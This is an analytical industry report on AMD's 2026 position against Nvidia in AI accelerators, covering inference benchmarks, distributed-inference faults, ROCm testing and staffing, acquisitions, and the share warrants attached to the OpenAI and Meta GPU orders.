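By early 2026, AMD's MI355X was competing with Nvidia's B200. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that a single AMD machine did more work per dollar than an Nvidia one in FP8 when both used SGLang. AMD also nearly doubled its output on DeepSeek R1 in FP4 from December to January. But the tests of GPT-OSS 120B still used an old AMD copy of vLLM because the official version crashed on the MI355X.

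Software fixes then came quickly. In March, fixes to vLLM and AMD's kernels made Kimi K2.5 respond up to 18 times as fast within 30 days, though such a large gain also means the model ran badly at first. When DeepSeek V4 and MiniMax M3 came out later in the year, AMD improved its results within weeks. Shan and colleagues report that the MI355X, using ATOM, caught up with the B200 on MiniMax M3.

Signal65, another testing firm, reported a similar result in July in *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026). The MI355X was 1.27 times as fast as the B200 on Qwen3-Next-80B when both ran vLLM, and 1.30 times as fast on GPT-OSS 120B when each ran its vendor's own engine. On Kimi K2.6 it was only 0.86 times as fast, though it moved ahead with many simultaneous users. It also cost about 40% less to rent, so by then the shortage of AMD clouds no longer cancelled out its advantage.

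Vendors' own entries in MLPerf Inference show the performance experts can get from a system. Other participants review the results, but each company chooses which models and machine sizes to enter. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that these choices made the version 6.0 results, published in April 2026, only partly comparable. Nvidia emphasised systems of up to 288 GPUs, while AMD compared eight-GPU machines.

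AMD also entered larger systems. On Llama 2 70B, eleven AMD machines each averaged 92% of a single machine's speed, and five partner entries came within 3.5% of AMD's own results, according to Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026). So the speed did not depend on one specially prepared machine. But this model fits on a single MI355X, so each GPU can answer different requests and hardly needs to communicate with the others.

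Version 6.1 followed in September. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X GPUs came first on DeepSeek R1. Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 systems had only 288 GPUs, so the ranking doesn't show which chip is faster. Nvidia's GB300 led on GPT-OSS 120B, and AMD beat the GB200 on Llama 2 70B.

### Why distributed inference took longer

Large services now combine three techniques to spread a model over several machines. The first is to process prompts on one group of GPUs and generate answers on another, so that a long new prompt doesn't interrupt answers in progress. The GPUs then have to send the intermediate results over the network, about 290 MB for a prompt of 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) on DeepSeek R1.

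The second technique applies to models like DeepSeek R1, which has 256 sub-networks called experts and uses only a few for each token. Spreading the experts across 64 GPUs instead of eight reduces the number each GPU must hold from 32 to four. This frees memory for more users, but the GPUs must constantly exchange data. The third technique is to store numbers in FP4.

Performance is easier to improve on a single machine because engineers can find the slowest kernel, rewrite it and measure the gain. In distributed inference, a kernel also has to work with a particular number format, a way of splitting the model and a network library. Each new technique multiplies the combinations to test. Each test needs several machines, and AMD's engineers had too few.

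In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found that many of AMD's optimisations worked well individually but poorly together. With prompt processing and answer generation on separate GPUs, the MI355X was competitive with the B200 in FP8 under SGLang. In FP4, the MI355X fell far behind the B200 with the same arrangement, and at higher response speeds it was slower than running the model on one AMD machine. They attributed the poor results to kernels and communication routines that AMD had not tuned for the combination.

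Some combinations also gave wrong answers. Until March 2026, DeepSeek R1 scored close to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when distributed inference on AMD divided the attention work by request. Otherwise it scored above 95%. AMD has fixed this fault.

Another fault depends on how many requests the system handles at once. Shan and colleagues found that with 64 requests in the answer-writing stage, DeepSeek R1 scored about 80% on GSM8K under SGLang, compared with about 94% at every other level they tested. In a worse form of the problem, the model wrote fluent nonsense and scored zero. Engineers traced that to a kernel that added its results to uncleared memory, and they fixed it in June. The drop to 80% remained on 25 July 2026. AMD attributed it to rare numerical cases that only this batch size triggers, and had declined to prioritize a fix. A buyer who tested accuracy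 with 32 requests and speed with 64 would have missed the drop.

AMD had made progress by then. It published its first recipe for distributed inference in FP4 in January 2026, many months after Nvidia, but it had one for MiniMax M3 on the day the model was released. SGLang began testing DeepSeek V4 every night on two AMD machines. Other combinations still failed, including one for Kimi that ended in a memory fault.

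Some of this work has to be redone for the MI455X, because its instructions differ from those of the MI355X. In July, SGLang's nightly job for the new chip built the software but did not test it, and no part of the stack could yet spread experts across many of these GPUs, which is the kind of work Helios is built for. According to *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026), AMD had reported 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek R1 by November, up to 30% more than Nvidia's published result for its newest system, Vera Rubin. The test was offline, meaning all requests were available from the start and nobody was waiting for an answer, so it shows little about how Helios would serve live users.

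### Long sessions with coding agents

Most of the inference tests so far used separate requests, often with about 8,000 tokens of input. Coding agents instead resend the whole session history to the model at every step, with a little added each time. SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark, released in August 2026, replays the pattern of 393 real sessions, with a median input of 142,000 tokens and a median answer of 444. A serving engine does well on this benchmark if it stores the intermediate results of earlier steps and retrieves them quickly.

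AMD lost much of its earlier gains on this test. MiniMax M3, the success of July, ran very poorly on AMD GPUs in long sessions because AMD had tuned its software for short, single requests. On Qwen3.5, with SGLang on both sides, Quilici and colleagues found Nvidia more than 20 times ahead at 90 tokens per second per user. The ratio may be this large partly because of the speed chosen. A system running close to its fastest response can serve very few users at once, so any rival that still has capacity will look many times better.

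The results for three other models depended on the engine:

| Model | MI355X with vLLM or SGLang | MI355X with ATOM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with B200 on vLLM per dollar until 21 August, then behind | Faster than B200 on vLLM, slower than B200 on SGLang |
| Kimi K3 | vLLM unusable for long sessions in the first week | Better value than a GB300 rack on vLLM in part of the range |
| GLM 5.3 | Nvidia up to 5 times cheaper at 150 tokens per second per user | Better value than a GB300 rack in part of the range |

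For GLM 5.3 at that speed, Quilici and colleagues calculate that Nvidia would remain cheaper even if the AMD chips were free, because the operator would still pay for power and space. The change on DeepSeek V4 Pro came from new vLLM code by Nvidia and Inferact, a company that works on vLLM. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* calls the race close, and AMD was planning further improvements.

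One cause of AMD's trouble was that HIP had no function for copying many pieces of data in one batch until ROCm 7.14. When GPU memory fills up, vLLM can move intermediate results to the machine's ordinary memory, which is fastest in batches. Without that function, vLLM had to copy the pieces one after another. On MiniMax M3, Nvidia's best configurations all stored results in ordinary memory once there were more than 20 sessions, and none of AMD's did.

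At moderate speeds, AMD can still be the cheaper choice. SemiAnalysis compares AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's B300 on GLM 5.3 at three response speeds. At the slowest, a million tokens cost $0.024 on the MI355X and $0.034 on the B300. At the fastest, they cost $0.094 on the MI355X and $0.088 on the B300. A company that runs agents overnight could save money with AMD, while one whose programmers wait for each reply may do better with Nvidia.

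## AMD's software investment and what its customers' orders show

AMD has put more people and machines into ROCm since 2024, but its engineers still have too few GPUs to test their work. Its largest customers have ordered gigawatts of its chips, but AMD is giving two of them its own shares in return, so the orders are weaker evidence of the software's quality than their size suggests.

### The diagnosis of 2024

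Tests of the MI300X in 2024 uncovered faults that AMD's own testing should have caught. For about two months that summer, PyTorch's built-in attention function ran so slowly on the MI300X during training that a CPU would have been faster. According to Patel and colleagues, nobody at AMD noticed until a user reported it. AMD had fixed another attention fault in its internal builds by the end of May but did not release the fix publicly until October. Yet late that year an AMD executive said the company ran more than 200,000 tests every night.

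AMD's engineers also had too few machines. The team behind RCCL, AMD's communication library, had steady access to fewer than 32 MI300X GPUs, or four machines at most, though many communication problems appear only at a much larger scale. Nvidia's equivalent team could use an internal cluster of 11,000 H100s. TensorWave, a cloud company in which AMD had invested, bought AMD's GPUs and then gave AMD free time on them so that AMD could fix its software.

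### What AMD changed

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, contacted the critics within hours of publication and met them the next morning. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) report in *AMD 2.0* that she acknowledged the gaps in ROCm and that she and her engineers questioned the critics for an hour and a half. In January 2025 AMD started a developer relations programme under Anush Elangovan, who leads its AI software. He answered complaints on social media and GitHub himself and had almost no full-time staff for developer relations. Patel and colleagues thought AMD needed at least 20 people for this work.

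AMD also added MI300-series GPUs to PyTorch's automated tests, which had included no MI300X for a year after the chip's launch. For one set of speed tests, AMD supplied the machines, while Meta had to pay for the Nvidia ones. Nvidia's GPUs still did better, passing more than 90% of the tests when PyTorch compiled models whose input sizes vary, compared with 77% for AMD's.

By April 2025 AMD said it was renting about 8,000 MI300 GPUs for its engineers. Patel and colleagues estimated that only 3,000 to 4,000 were consistently available, because AMD rented for short periods, usually less than a year. Nvidia keeps its clusters for several years, so its engineers can try ideas that may fail, while at AMD each hour of GPU time counted against somebody's budget.

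Pay was another weakness. AMD compared its salaries with those of chip and networking companies such as Arm and Cisco, but the engineers it needed could work for Nvidia, Google or an AI lab. Some engineers who turned AMD down said the work felt like porting features Nvidia had written two years earlier.

Since then AMD has released ROCm more often and moved more of its work upstream, where other developers see and test it. For example, AMD had maintained its own copy of NIXL, Nvidia's open-source library for moving data between machines in distributed inference, so its engineers had to repeat work that others got automatically. In May 2026 an AMD engineer submitted AMD support to the original, and Nvidia's maintainers accepted it on 4 June, after he showed that it left the CUDA version unchanged. Shan and colleagues say they had to urge AMD to try. AMD cannot count on such cooperation for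 every library, since in 2025 Nvidia declined to help it adapt RCCL to a major revision of NCCL.

Some of AMD's most important software still depends on very few people. MoRI, its communication software for distributed inference, has a long list of features planned for the second half of 2026, including support for Helios. Five or six engineers are responsible for all of them.

### Gating tests and the shortage of July 2026

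vLLM runs automated tests on each proposed change before accepting it. If a gating test fails, the programmer has to fix the change first. Failures in other tests are reported but don't block the change. Most vLLM developers work mainly on Nvidia GPUs, so without gating tests on AMD machines they can break the AMD version and not find out. AMD's engineers then have to find the fault later, perhaps after users have installed it.

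A high overall pass rate can therefore be misleading. If 95% of tests pass but none is a gating test, the faults behind the other 5% can all reach users. Shan and colleagues look at how many of CUDA's gating tests have an AMD equivalent, and how many of those equivalents pass. They accuse AMD's leaders of citing the pass rate on non-gating tests when asked about quality.

Gating tests need reliable machines. If the AMD machines are down, every vLLM contributor has to wait, including those who have never used an AMD GPU, so a project will soon stop requiring the tests. AMD's engineers had been making good progress towards its July 2026 goal for vLLM's gating tests, but AMD missed the goal because its managers moved clusters from the vLLM team to other work and the remaining machines were unstable. Tests of AMD's own network card with Kubernetes, the system most companies use to manage inference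 across machines, had not begun to match those for Nvidia's card.

AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X GPUs for its developers that month and planned to add another 6,000 GPUs later in the year. Shan and colleagues estimate that even with these additions, AMD's stable capacity would be less than a tenth of Nvidia's. They rely partly on complaints from AMD's engineers, and they are advisers who have long urged AMD to buy more. But the missed vLLM goal is consistent with their account.

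AI agents increase the shortage. An engineer working on distributed inference used to need a few machines, but may now run dozens of agents that each need GPUs to test their code. Agents could help AMD's staff do much more work, but only if AMD has enough machines. In July AMD said its engineers would use Claude widely and that it would work with Anthropic on ROCm, which will add to the demand for GPUs.

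The MI455X, which needs its own kernels, also adds to it. AMD had planned to start nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang on the MI455X by late July, but then moved the date to October.

### The companies AMD bought

AMD has also bought companies, mostly for their engineers:

| Company | Date | Disclosed price | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mipsology | August 2023 | – | Inference software and its developers |
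| Nod.ai | October 2023 | – | Compiler engineers |
| Silo AI | August 2024 | $665 million | Scientists and engineers who build and train models |
| Brium | June 2025 | – | Compiler and inference engineers |
| Untether AI (staff only) | June 2025 | – | Engineers for compilers, kernels and chip design |
| Lamini (staff only) | June 2025 | – | Specialists in adapting language models |
| MK1 | November 2025 | – | Fast inference software for Instinct GPUs |
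| MEXT | June 2026 | – | Software and engineers for using memory efficiently |
| Taalas | Agreed August 2026 | – | Specialised inference chips |

The compiler teams are the most relevant to lock-in because better compilers reduce the number of kernels that developers must write by hand for AMD's chips. When AMD (2023) completed its purchase of Nod.ai, it noted that the company's engineers were major contributors to Torch-MLIR and IREE, open-source projects that turn a model into code for different makes of chip. Elangovan, who had led Nod.ai, joined AMD with them. AMD (2025) said Brium's team would work on Triton and on the low-precision number formats of the MI350 series.

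AMD bought Mipsology, which had written inference software for AMD's reprogrammable chips. *AMD Acquires Mipsology to Deepen AI Inference Software Capabilities* (Boppana, 2023) announced a wider role for Mipsology's team in AMD's AI software. AMD later bought MK1, whose inference software was already processing more than a trillion tokens a day when the purchase was completed, according to AMD's lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2025).

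Silo AI built models for large companies such as Philips and Unilever, so buying it gave AMD people who use ROCm as customers do. AMD paid entirely in cash (AMD, 2024). In the year before the deal, it had also invested more than $125 million in a dozen AI companies (ITPro, *AMD's acquisition spree continues with $665 million deal for Silo AI*).

AMD could also have afforded more GPUs for its engineers. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues urged it to commit to a cluster of at least 10,000 GPUs for several years. At an assumed $2 per GPU per hour, that would cost about $175 million a year, so the money AMD spent on Silo AI would have covered almost four years.

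AMD's latest purchases have less to do with ROCm. It has agreed to buy Taalas, which builds an AI model directly into a chip's circuits (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon*), and World Labs, which develops models of the physical world. AMD expects to complete both deals by the end of 2026.

### How a warrant works as a discount

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install enough AMD GPUs over several years to use 6 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million shares, about 10% of the company. Meta made a similar agreement in February 2026, also for 6 gigawatts.

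A warrant is a right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price, which for OpenAI is one cent per share. OpenAI can use the warrant only in stages, as it buys more GPUs and AMD's share price reaches set levels, the last of which is $600.

Suppose a customer pays AMD $10 billion for racks and earns the right to buy 10 million shares at one cent each. If the shares trade at $300, the customer can buy them for $100,000 and sell them for $3 billion. The racks then cost it about $7 billion, a discount of 30%. At $600 a share, the discount is 60%. AMD still receives $10 billion in cash. Its other shareholders bear the cost, because each of their shares represents a smaller part of the company.

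At $600 a share, OpenAI's full warrant would be worth $96 billion. Shan and colleagues estimate that the full rebate for OpenAI or Meta would come to nearly 105% of what it pays AMD, which implies that 6 gigawatts would cost about $90 billion. Neither customer could count on the full rebate when it signed, because it would have to buy the full 6 gigawatts and AMD's shares would have to reach a price they may never reach.

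Under American accounting rules, a company that gives shares to a customer generally treats them as a price cut and deducts their value from revenue. The warrants' effect on AMD's accounts was a main topic when the company presented its results in November 2026, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

### What the orders say about ROCm

A company that pays full price for AMD GPUs must expect them to be worth that price plus the cost of moving its software. A large enough discount can cover that cost, so a buyer may order even if it expects to spend years repairing the software. In April 2025, before the warrant existed, Patel and colleagues reported that OpenAI was interested in AMD GPUs only if they were very cheap.

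The orders are still some evidence of ROCm's quality, because power and data-centre space are scarce, and a company that fills a site with GPUs it can't use loses far more than their price. OpenAI and Meta must therefore expect ROCm to work well enough for their own models. The orders are much weaker evidence that ROCm would work for other companies, because OpenAI and Meta can write their own kernels. OpenAI is the main maintainer of Triton. In 2024 Meta wrote HIP kernels by hand to run models on the MI300X, and it didn't use the chip for serious training. A company that depends on AMD's public libraries can't work around their faults like this.

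Meta's order shows even less about language models. Most of it is for a version of the MI455X with half the computing silicon and half the memory stacks. Meta's infrastructure teams chose this version for recommendation systems, which select the posts and advertisements a user sees. They chose it before Meta formed TBD Lab, the group that develops its most advanced language models. Shan and colleagues report that TBD Lab has no interest in the smaller chip and would much prefer Nvidia's Rubin.

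Anthropic's agreement, announced in July 2026, covers up to 2 gigawatts, with deliveries starting in the first half of 2027. AMD announced no warrant but committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. AMD would receive shares in return, so the investment is a smaller concession than a rebate, but it does help a customer pay. At the price implied for OpenAI, 2 gigawatts would cost about $30 billion, so AMD's investment would cover roughly a sixth. Anthropic also knew ROCm already from using the MI355X. Its order is better evidence for the software than OpenAI's or Meta's, although Anthropic too can write its own kernels. Tom Brown, its head of compute, also said that Anthropic needs more capacity and wants several kinds of hardware so that it can run each job on the kind that suits it best, which are reasons that have little to do with ROCm.

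Microsoft has said it will install AMD's Helios racks. It had bought the MI300X but skipped the next two chips because of poor software and unreliable memory from Samsung, according to Shan and colleagues. They expect OpenAI to be the main user of Microsoft's Helios racks. If they are right, the order partly reflects demand that AMD's warrant helped to create, which makes it weaker evidence that Microsoft's opinion of the software has improved.

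### From orders to working racks

Helios has been hard to build. Each rack sends data between its GPUs and switches at speeds that weaken the signal in the copper cables. Shan and colleagues estimated in July that up to 85% of these links needed retimers, chips that restore the signal, or more than 550 retimers per rack. The trays also contain many loose cables, each of which could cause a fault during assembly. Nvidia had trouble with similar cables in an earlier system and removed them from its Vera Rubin racks, but by then it was too late for AMD to change Helios.

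In November, Su told investors that AMD had begun shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running, according to Kovar (2026) in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. She said these customers were running their latest models on the racks with very strong performance, but she gave no figures. Meta was still testing early systems, according to a Reuters report cited by 박 (2026) in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*.

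The agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic total up to 14 gigawatts. AMD's customers plan to install about 3 gigawatts in 2027, so most of the announced capacity would come after that. If ROCm or Helios disappoints, customers can slow their installations, and OpenAI and Meta would then earn fewer AMD shares.

### AMD's place in the market

AMD's data-centre revenue rose 97% to $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That figure includes EPYC server processors, which don't depend on ROCm and also had record sales, so AMD's revenue from AI chips was lower. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was already $51.2 billion a year earlier, about six times AMD's $8.5 billion, and it has grown quickly since. Su expects AMD's total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, with data-centre chips supplying about four-fifths of it.

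Matsumoto (2025), in *AMD's GPU Ecosystem Keeps Rolling*, rightly calls AMD Nvidia's primary rival in GPUs, but Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same work without being GPUs. Anthropic uses both on a large scale, and in October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs. Google and Amazon also have enough AI work of their own to justify years of software development before any outsider buys a chip. OpenAI is building an accelerator too, and has chosen AMD's server processors to run alongside it. AMD is therefore one of several challengers for the business of the largest AI labs. It has a stronger claim to be the main challenger for the business of companies that already have CUDA code and want to buy machines for their own data centres, because HIP lets them keep most of that code and neither Google nor Amazon offers a close equivalent.

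Moving to AMD does little to protect a buyer from parts shortages. TSMC in Taiwan makes advanced chips for both AMD and Nvidia, and both companies need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. AMD's MI455X uses TSMC's newest process, while its rivals use an older one, so AMD and Nvidia don't compete directly for all the same production lines. But each MI455X needs 12 stacks of memory, compared with eight for Nvidia's Rubin. AMD can use slower stacks than Nvidia, and these are easier to obtain. Even so, AMD dropped a plan to give each GPU a second pool of up to a terabyte of cheaper memory, probably because memory was scarce.
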